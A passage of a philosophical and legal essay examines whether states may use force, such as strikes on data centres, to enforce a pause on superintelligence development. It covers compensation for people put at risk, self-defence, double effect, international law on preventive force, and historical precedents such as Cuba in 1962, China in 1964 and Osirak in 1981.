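The ex ante view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, seems to rank the schemes equally, because a one in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents on average. An advance payment of a dollar would be the better offer. The airlines could then tell Jeb after his accident that they had already paid him. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that ex ante contractualists cannot avoid it.

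Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, defends the principle that victims must receive compensation when a risk turns into harm, and that everyone who benefits from the risk must share the cost. This principle would protect Jeb. Cai sees it as a case for social insurance. If a strike protected the whole world, the principle would require many countries to help pay the injured. Endörfer agrees that society needs something like Cai's principle but denies that the ex ante view can justify it.

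Endörfer considers several replies:

- **A duty of aid.** People should help Jeb because he is badly hurt, whatever they paid him before. But if this means only taking him to hospital, he is still far worse off than he need be. If it means giving him the equivalent of $500,000, the rival ex post view could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose one of its main advantages.
- **Fear.** Cai argues that guaranteed compensation reassures people. Endörfer replies that a one in a million risk causes little fear, and that a slightly larger advance payment could make up for it.
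- **Risk aversion.** Most people would rather have insurance than a gamble with the same average value. Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough payment, such as $10,000.
- **Paying both.** The airlines could give everyone 50 cents and also pay the injured. But an advance payment of a dollar would be worth just as much on average, so the original problem returns.

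The reply from risk aversion is weaker than it first looks, because most people would probably accept far less than $10,000. Paying that much to ten million people would cost $100 billion, and the passengers who had to fund it could object. But it would not be strange for someone to accept $5 to give up cover against a one in a million accident. Jeb would then get nothing more if he was the one hit.

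Jeb might have less to complain about if he could have used his 50 cents to buy insurance. People who live near a military target usually can't do this, since ordinary home insurance excludes war. A state planning a strike should therefore promise to pay those it injures, not just hand out small sums beforehand.

Compensation also weakens the objection that the ex post view, which counts a foreseeable victim's harm in full, would forbid air travel. If Jeb receives enough to make up for his injury, his complaint no longer outweighs the passengers' complaints. Endörfer adds that some conduct remains wrong even with full compensation, such as firing at strangers' legs with a revolver that has five of its six chambers loaded. When the expected harm is death, compensation cannot offset the complaint, and the ex post view may permit imposing the risk only if doing so prevents more deaths than it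 causes, as when ambulances are allowed to run red lights.

### How existing schemes pay

Governments already run compensation schemes for useful activities that sometimes injure people. The table compares two American laws and an international treaty.

| Scheme | Who pays | Must the victim prove fault? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, created in 1986 | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | No | $250,000 for a death and at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, with medical costs and lost earnings extra for survivors |
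| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear operators, through $500 million of insurance per site and then a levy on every large reactor | Not after the most serious accidents | About $16 billion per accident in 2024 |
| Space Liability Convention, 1972 | The state that launched the object | No, if the damage is on the ground | None |

Congress set up the vaccine programme after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Injured people must apply to it before suing a manufacturer. They must link the injury to the vaccine, but the programme presumes the link for some listed conditions that appear soon after vaccination. It has paid out more than $5 billion. The scheme comes close to Cai's principle, because everyone who buys a vaccine contributes, through a tax, to helping the few whom vaccines harm. A similar tax on AI computing could pay people whom AI systems injure. The programme's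 weakness is its fixed amounts. It pays only half as much for a death as Endörfer imagines paying for Jeb's arm, and inflation had cut the value of that payment by more than half by 2025.

The Price-Anderson Act was meant to help start a nuclear industry that private insurers would not fully cover. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance can pay, all the other operators must contribute, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety. The act also caps their liability. Beyond the cap, victims depend on a promise that Congress will consider further help. The gap could be large, since the Fukushima accident in Japan has led to more than ten trillion yen (roughly $70 billion) in compensation. The act also excludes claims from an act of war, so an attack on a nuclear plant that powered a data centre could leave people living near the plant without this cover.

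The Space Liability Convention is the closest model for compensating people harmed by airstrikes, because it requires one state to pay for harm in another even if nobody was at fault. Canada invoked it after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about six million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

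Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs in a case where the source of the damage was clear and nobody had been hurt. A bombed state would probably find it harder to collect from an attacker that thought the strike was justified. Individuals cannot bring claims under the convention, so they depend on a government to do it for them. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by making states pay into a fund before they are allowed to use force, and by letting injured residents claim from it directly.

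### When the victims are dead or nobody can pay

Money paid after a death can support the victim's family, but it does nothing for the victim. If a whole town dies, there may be few relatives left to receive it. A nuclear war could destroy the government that owed the money, along with the banks and the goods that money buys. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct unfairness when a risk is reversible but necessarily fails when it is irreversible, so there is a shared responsibility to regulate irreversible risks fairly beforehand.

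Advance payment avoids part of this problem, because people can enjoy the money while they are alive. Nozick suggested that people could also sell the right to any payment due after their death. But no developer could pay the sums required when the risk is large. American agencies value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, so a developer that imposed this risk on eight billion people would owe them $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. For a one-in-a-million risk, it would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total.

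A state enforcing a pause might owe much less. In the earlier example with invented figures, enforcement raised the overall risk of death only for people living beside a target, by one percentage point. If 1,000 people lived there, the state would owe them $100 million in total, which a large country could afford. But if the state has exaggerated the danger from AI, it may have made billions of people less safe and may owe them far more than it can pay. The people beside the target could also refuse the money, and paying them anyway would not mean they had consented.

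Insurance can pay for disasters, and *Compensation for Victims of Disasters* (He and Faure, 2021) argues that insurance arranged in advance can also help reduce the risk of them. For instance, an insurer might charge an AI company less for letting outside experts test its models. *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance* (Faure, 2022) describes a European Parliament proposal to make liability insurance compulsory for some operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission withdrew its own draft directive on AI liability in 2025.

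Insurance gives companies no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer interested only in profit could ignore that risk when setting its prices. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. People would still be alive to collect those damages, but the proposal would not help if the first serious accident killed everyone.

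A standing fund would be most useful after a limited disaster, such as a mistaken strike or an AI system that disabled a region's hospitals. It could pay for treatment and rebuilding before courts decided who was to blame. To be reliable, it would need money from both AI developers and the states prepared to use force. That money should be kept where a single attack could not destroy it.

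## Does self-defence permit endangering bystanders?

A woman may kill a man who is trying to murder her if nothing less will stop him. She does not need his consent, and she owes his family no compensation. A state that destroys a data centre to prevent human extinction might claim the same right of defence. But missile strikes on data centres also kill people who threaten nobody, and the danger from an AI project may be years away or may not exist.

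### Who has lost the right not to be harmed?

The murderer is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others. Unlike punishment, liability permits harming him only while doing so would help to stop the attack, and only as much as that requires.

Philosophers disagree about what someone has to do to become liable to defensive harm. Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car develops a freak fault and veers towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save herself only by blowing up the car with a grenade, which will kill the driver. McMahan thinks the driver is liable even though he is blameless, because he chose to do something he knew could endanger others and she did not.

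Jonathan Quong disagrees, arguing that careful driving spreads its small risks fairly and benefits nearly everyone, including people without cars, so the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home. Helen Frowe replies that the good done by buses and delivery vans cannot justify one man's trip to the cinema. In her view, he may take the risk only if he is willing to accept the consequences when things go wrong. He has to pay for a fence he knocks down, and if his car is about to kill someone, he may not stop her from defending herself.

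Feinberg's hiker gives Frowe some support. The hiker was right to break into the cabin but still has to pay for the furniture, so people can owe something for a harm even if they were not at fault. But going from owing money to losing one's life is a much bigger step.

An AI developer who sincerely believes that a system is safe resembles the careful driver, but imposes a far larger risk. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. No careful driver would accept such odds, and Quong's defence of driving would not cover a developer who did. Nor could the developer meet Frowe's condition, since nobody can bear the harm of human extinction on everyone else's behalf.

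Even so, the developer is liable only if the system really would kill people. Frowe stresses that taking a risk is not enough to make someone liable. The pedestrian may destroy the car when it is about to hit her, but she may not kill the driver at his front door to stop him from setting out. A training run is hard to place between these two moments, because it threatens nobody if the developer is right about safety, but there may be no later chance to stop the system if the developer is wrong.

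A state that attacked an AI project it wrongly believed to be dangerous would be like the householder in another of McMahan's cases. The police have warned the householder that a killer is nearby, and when the killer's harmless twin knocks to ask for a telephone, the householder attacks him with a knife. It is reasonable for the householder to believe that the twin is the killer, but the twin has lost no rights and may fight back. The staff of a harmless AI project may likewise defend themselves, even if the attacker has good evidence that they are dangerous.

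Technicians who keep the chips running are less responsible than the people who decide what to train. Those who know they are helping to build a superintelligence resemble workers in a weapons factory, whom many philosophers of war consider liable while they are at work. Technicians who believe they are maintaining an ordinary cloud service have a much better claim to be bystanders. Someone who is only slightly responsible may also be liable to a small harm but not to death.

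A cleaner in a building where advanced AI is trained is almost certainly not liable to defensive harm. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, proposes that an activity is foreseeably risky if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Driving and training advanced AI fit this description, but mopping a corridor does not endanger outsiders in this way. The cleaner only makes the building slightly more useful, as does someone who delivers food there.

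A strike on a data centre can also endanger many bystanders who never go near the building. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* points out that data centres support banking and healthcare, and that damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. A patient whose hospital's computers stop working after a strike has done nothing to lose her right not to be harmed.

### Double effect

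Endangering people who are not liable needs another justification. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with both good and bad effects on four conditions:

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the person acting does not intend the bad effect;
- the bad effect is not a means to the good one;
- the good is important enough to justify the bad.

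Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory and foresees that the blast will kill the families next door. The other bombs the families to break the enemy's morale. If the raids kill the same number of people and do equal good, the doctrine may permit the first but forbids the second.

A strike on AI chips can meet double effect's conditions about intention, because the cleaner's death does not help stop the project. Killing researchers so that nobody can rebuild it would not meet those conditions, and attackers would need to show that the researchers were liable to be killed. Sanctions can also fail the conditions if their purpose is to make ordinary people suffer until their government gives in. Sanctions are usually gentler than force, but double effect can make them harder to justify than a strike that does the same amount of harm.

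Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must actively try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some extra risk to themselves. Forces attacking an AI facility might have to strike at night, when fewer people are at work, or give up surprise by warning the staff. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty is less strict, requiring states to protect civilians only where the mission allows it.

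Developers can pass the test of intention just as easily, because they do not want anyone to die and nobody's death would help them. So whether double effect permits either side to go ahead depends on proportionality.

Philippa Foot showed in 1967 that double effect can also permit too much. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be an unintended side effect and five people would live, but most people think the hospital must not make the gas.

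### Redirecting a threat or creating a new one

The hospital case contrasts with the trolley problem, which Foot introduced and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In Thomson's version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think he may do so. Thomson suggested in 1985 that the cases differ because the bystander redirects an existing threat, whereas the hospital creates a new one.

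An airstrike to enforce an AI pause creates a new threat rather than redirecting the one posed by a superintelligence. It exposes a small town to explosions and the wider world to a war that might otherwise never have happened. Redirection would be more like diverting an escaped AI program from a continent's hospitals into the computer network of one small region.

The hospital case is an imperfect comparison. Its sixth patient was safe until the staff made the gas, but people who live near the data centre may already be in danger from AI. If the strike would reduce that danger, their complaint against it is weaker.

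Developers also create a new threat. A developer who risks everyone's life to cure diseases closely resembles the hospital in Foot's example, since the aim is to save patients and some of the people endangered are not ill.

### Lesser evil

On a lesser-evil justification, harming a bystander infringes a right that the bystander still has, but is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. Saving slightly more people than the act kills is not enough, especially when the act creates a new threat. Philosophers have not agreed on how much greater the prevented harm must be.

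Suppose a strike is certain to kill ten bystanders and has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people. The expected number of deaths is about 2.5 million, nearly all of them from the war. The strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to save as many people as it kills in expectation, counting only the eight billion alive now. It would have to lower that chance by about three points to save a hundred times as many as it kills.

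People who think extinction is likely will find even the second requirement easy to meet. But a government that multiplied eight billion lives by a probability of its own choosing could justify almost any attack. A lesser-evil argument therefore needs good evidence both that the project is dangerous and that the strike would stop it. The strike must also be the least harmful way for the state to stop the project.

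Many philosophers think that people who have not forfeited their rights may defend themselves even against a justified attacker. On this view, an air-defence crew could be right to shoot down bombers that threaten the town below, even if the bombing is justified, and a war could begin without either side acting wrongly.

### How near must the danger be?

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still cite his words as the classic test of imminence.

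The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think the *Caroline* test survives and permits pre-emptive force, meaning force against an imminent attack. A panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General took the second view in 2004. It added that a state wanting to use preventive force, meaning force against a more distant danger, should take its case to the Security Council.

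If a prisoner's captors plan to kill him next week and he can escape only tonight, he may use force tonight. This suggests that imminence matters mainly as evidence that an attack is likely and that nothing gentler would stop it. Some lawyers therefore argue that a state may act at its last feasible opportunity to defend itself, provided the enemy is clearly committed to attacking.

Walzer also rejects a strict test of imminence. He would allow a state to strike first if its enemy shows a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met these conditions in 1967. He would not allow a war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger, because a rival's strength does not show that it will attack.

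David Luban argued in 2004 that a general right to preventive war would make war much more common, because two rivals who feared each other's future strength would each have a reason to attack first. He made an exception for preventive war against states whose violent record, militaristic ideology and growing arsenal make an eventual attack very likely.

McMahan is more willing to accept preventive war in principle. For him, the main difficulty is that it kills soldiers who have not yet done anything to make themselves liable, such as conscripts who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. The case against an AI project is stronger in this respect, because its leaders are already doing the work that creates the danger.

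### Does self-defence cover superintelligence?

Article XII allows force before anyone has built a superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares the creation of one by a state outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". MIRI's drafters reason that nobody could defeat a superintelligence once it existed, so a state that waited for an imminent attack would act too late. If they are right, a state's last chance to defend itself comes during development, just as the prisoner's only chance to escape is tonight.

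Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also use the language of self-defence when the threat is political domination. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening sabotage helps to preserve a balance of power. Walzer's objection to wars against a rival's growing strength applies directly to this argument.

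The same reasoning could justify many other wars. China and the United States could each claim that the other's AI companies threatened it with irreversible harm. A low-lying island state could say that foreign power stations would permanently flood its territory, and countries could bomb each other's virus laboratories for fear of a leak.

A defender of Article XII could limit the argument to threats of human extinction, which would exclude the island's claim. But some people fear that an engineered virus or a nuclear war could also cause extinction, so the argument needs a further condition, such as strong evidence that a particular project is close to disaster. Article XII has no such condition, because any unauthorised training run above the treaty's limits is enough to trigger it.

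States might also use the language of self-defence to protect an advantage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge a preventive war over human-level AI unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on this AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely. But if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

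Force is not necessary if reassurance would work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI gave it the power to do so. Such assurances could calm fears of domination, but they would do little to reassure a government that expected the United States to lose control of the system.

### The legal case for Article XII

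Self-defence in law is a response to an armed attack, and a company that trains a dangerous model by accident has neither attacked anyone nor decided to. Even lawyers who accept the last-window test require an enemy who is committed to attacking. A state building AI weapons for a planned invasion might meet that requirement, but exceeding a limit on computing is not enough to meet it.

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let machines with embodied AI authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent. They call this position, which departs from the usual view, "highly provocative".

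Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent. It lets the Security Council authorise military action against threats to peace, which could include a dangerous AI project. But the council must approve the action, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. Article XII would let a state attack without the council's approval.

States that joined the treaty have arguably consented to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial parallel, since it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers dispute how far such advance consent can go, because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. In any case, this consent would not cover states outside the treaty.

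A state could instead plead necessity, which in law can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, discusses as an example the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck in 1967 to burn off oil that threatened its coast, and no state protested. But necessity cannot excuse aggression, and bombing an abandoned ship is very different from bombing a working data centre in another country.

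Article XII therefore has a poor legal basis for action against states outside the treaty, unless the Security Council approves. MAIM has a similar problem, because the Charter forbids threatening unlawful force as well as using it. States could change the law by agreement, and a new rule might be wise if the danger were clear. Until then, an attacker would have to defend a strike as a justified breach of the law.

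### Making states answer for preventive force

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 that preventive force could be legitimate under strict institutional checks. A state would have to present its evidence to the Security Council before acting. If the council failed to act responsibly, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would investigate afterwards and could penalise the state if its case turned out to be unjustified. States that had opposed a justified action would also have to answer for their opposition.

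| | Buchanan and Keohane's scheme | Article XII in the book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent massive violations of basic human rights | To prevent superintelligence |
| Approval before force | Required | Not required |
| Evidence | The state presents it beforehand | The state decides whether it is credible and publishes a statement when it acts or later |
| Review afterwards | By an impartial body | By a council of member states |
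| Who may face penalties | The attacker, and states that wrongly blocked action | The attacker |

Buchanan and Keohane's scheme is better for people near a target, because other governments must hear the case for an attack while it can still be stopped. It also gives the attacker a reason not to exaggerate its case. Its weakness is that it is slow. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for settling disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before using force. They accept that no agreement could stop a state from acting when it believes its security depends on doing so.

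Superintelligence makes both kinds of penalty harder to apply. If states blocked a strike and humanity then went extinct, nobody would be left to punish them. A successful strike would prevent the system from being finished, so nobody could be sure that it would have been dangerous. Investigators could still check the attacker's claims about how many chips the site held and whether the training run exceeded the limit. The attacker should therefore have to make specific claims like these before it acts, not just assert that the project threatened humanity.

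### The probability of escalation

A single airstrike or commando raid is much smaller than a war, and some philosophers have proposed separate rules for limited force. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, discusses one of them, the "probability of escalation" condition, which counts against a limited strike that is likely to lead to open war. Limited force should replace a larger conflict rather than lead to one, and Daniel Brunstetter, on whose work Renic draws, argues for a general presumption against escalation because the consequences of a wide war are so destructive and unpredictable.

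MAIM fits this condition badly, because the lower steps on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder rely partly on the threat of further escalation to be effective. A covert cyberattack that damages only training data could satisfy the condition, but bombing a nuclear-armed state's most valuable AI project probably could not.

If each strike had an independent 2 per cent chance of starting a war, twenty strikes during a long pause would have a 33 per cent chance of starting at least one. Governments should therefore apply the condition to the whole campaign.

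Renic doubts that anyone can estimate such risks precisely. Leaders have often overestimated their chances of victory, and many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022. Renic argues that AI forecasting tools would not solve the problem, because they could encourage false confidence and cannot settle what counts as success. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, but the country then collapsed.

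Destroying a data centre might delay an AI project by only a few months, or lead its developers to continue in secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that even if states restrained each other's projects by threatening sabotage, one of them could still build a dangerous system. A strike that does not stop the project for long may leave people facing both the danger from AI and a new danger of war.

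### What international lawyers wrote in 2025 and 2026

Recent legal writing supports regulating AI more than it supports bombing AI facilities. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They accept that the principle's exact legal content is disputed.

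If states have a legal duty to regulate AI developers at home, a government that lets its companies risk everyone's lives is breaking the law. But that duty would not give a state the right to attack developers abroad. The precautionary principle also applies to such an attack, since it could start a nuclear war, which would also be irreversible.

States must take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal applied this rule when it held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged land in the United States. The rule could also cover AI training. A country threatened by a breach may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending trade obligations, but not with force.

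Others want new rules or institutions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues for an AI institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency and notes that China formally proposed a dedicated body in July 2025. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) more cautiously asks whether international law is the right tool.

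*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, a state would find it harder to claim that force was its last resort. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) points out that existing rules concentrate on starting and fighting wars and neglect the development of military technology in peacetime.

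Lawyers have also considered real attacks on data centres. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, discuss reports from March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine how Russia and Ukraine justified similar attacks. These strikes took place during wars and were not attempts to prevent superintelligence, so they are poor precedents for Article XII.

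The laws of war would still restrict a state that had a right to use force. Under the usual definition, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could qualify, but a commercial laboratory with no military role probably would not, however dangerous its research. Even when a target is lawful, attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they expect. It is doubtful whether lowering a disputed risk of extinction counts as such an advantage.

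The state that hosts a data centre has responsibilities too. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that where governments allow data centres to be built in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A government that put a secret AI project beneath a hospital would share the blame if an attack killed the patients. The attacker would still have to count their deaths as a harm of the attack, because the patients did not choose to be near the project.

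## What do arms control and attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Governments have several times had to choose between attacking a weapons programme they thought intolerable, putting pressure on its owners and living with it. These cases are the closest precedents for an enforced AI pause. Archives on some of them have since opened, so historians can compare what leaders believed with what was true.

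### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, from which missiles could reach Washington within minutes. Most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers pressed him to bomb the sites and then invade, his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen told the Harvard Gazette (2007). When Kennedy asked how the Soviet Union would react, the air force general Curtis LeMay assured him that it would not respond, according to Time. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in exchange for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

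Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette attributes the same range to historians and gives an estimate of 100 million deaths. Khrushchev had created much of this danger by sending the missiles in secret, but Kennedy consulted only about a dozen advisers in choosing how to respond. Leaders in Congress learned of his decision only hours before the public did, and the people of Cuba, Europe and the Soviet Union had no say.

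Neither man knew how large the risk was. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 battlefield nuclear warheads. American intelligence detected none of them, and planners mistook nuclear-armed cruise missiles within range of the US base at Guantánamo Bay for conventional coastal defences. Soviet commanders were able to fire the weapons without asking Moscow, though historians still dispute whether they had permission. The institute concludes that they would in all likelihood have fired them if American troops had landed. American estimates of the danger of an invasion therefore left out the most likely way for it to become a nuclear war.

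The blockade was dangerous too. On 27 October American ships and aircraft forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface with practice depth charges, searchlights and warning fire. In recollections collected by the National Security Archive (2022), several crewmen say the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the submarine's one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer beside him, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. Those crewmen were not on the conning tower when Savitsky gave the order, but Arkhipov's guarded account is consistent with theirs.

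Kennedy had picked the gentler measure, but one officer's judgement may have been all that kept it from leading to a nuclear attack. The submarine incident suggests that a government enforcing an AI pause can't assume sanctions or sabotage are safe just because it does not intend them as acts of war.

### China, 1963–64

Kennedy also feared a Chinese bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected China's first test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how his officials considered air strikes and a commando raid from Taiwan, and twice sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, without success. Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson,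 2001) summarises a military study from April 1963 that considered options up to nuclear attacks on the Chinese sites, and warned that even these might not make China accept a test ban.

*An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, by the State Department planner Robert Johnson (1964), concluded that an attack would at best put the sites out of operation for perhaps four to five years. The United States might miss some of them, and once China had rebuilt the rest, Washington would have to decide whether to attack again in worse circumstances. A more lasting effect would require destroying research laboratories, which look like any other building from the air, and probably killing scientists and engineers as well. China might retaliate against Taiwan, whose people would then suffer the consequences of an American decision. Johnson thought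 a nuclear-armed China would probably be cautious, and that the danger did not justify such risks.

On 15 September 1964, four of President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked American attack, and Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. He was campaigning for re-election as the candidate of peace, which may have influenced him. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

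American intelligence had wrongly expected that China would not test a bomb before 1965 and that the bomb would use plutonium rather than uranium. Analysts also believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but China had built a plant there for nuclear fuel components. Bombing the site would have destroyed a plant useful to the programme, but not the reactor that commanders would have thought they were hitting.

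China announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbours with them. Burr and Richelson conclude that an American strike on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The decision not to strike still had drawbacks. Officials had feared that a Chinese bomb would encourage other countries to build their own, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan did so in 1998. Leaders who fear a superintelligence could object that China's caution could be predicted from its past behaviour and military weakness, while a new kind of AI system has no such record.

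### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made several nuclear bombs and that there would have been "another Holocaust". The Israeli cabinet authorised the raid in secret. Israel attacked before the reactor held working fuel, so that the bombing would not spread radiation over Baghdad, and on a Sunday, when it expected the foreign staff to be away. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel agreed to compensate the French civilian's family.

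The attackers took about as much care to spare bystanders as anyone is likely to take in a preventive strike, but it is much more doubtful whether the strike held back Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

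Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear efforts had been drifting, according to the summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, and the reactor was poorly designed for making weapons material. Inspectors were also monitoring it. After the raid, Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

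Supporters of the raid can answer that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and that a slower route gave other countries more time. The extra time mattered only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and provoked a war that interrupted the programme. Israel could not have counted on that war in 1981.

### Studies of many attacks

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, analysed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support.

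In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. She argues that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, while one partway to a bomb may either give up or try harder. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the first description. Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, before it began operating, and Syria bulldozed the ruins.

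If AI projects follow the same pattern, a strike would work best against a country with one large data centre and few researchers, and worst against the United States or China, the countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and attackers do not choose targets at random. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, which made success more likely. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They found that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If governments judge AI projects in the same way, they will be less likely to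 treat force as a last resort the more they fear a project.

A list of completed attacks also leaves out those that nearly happened. Fuhrmann reports that India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and that her government called it off at the last minute. He thinks the strike could well have led to war. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's reactors, American officials were prepared "to risk a war" to stop the programme. Many of those who would have died lived in South Korea, within range of the North's artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang led to a negotiated freeze instead.

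### Iraq, 2003

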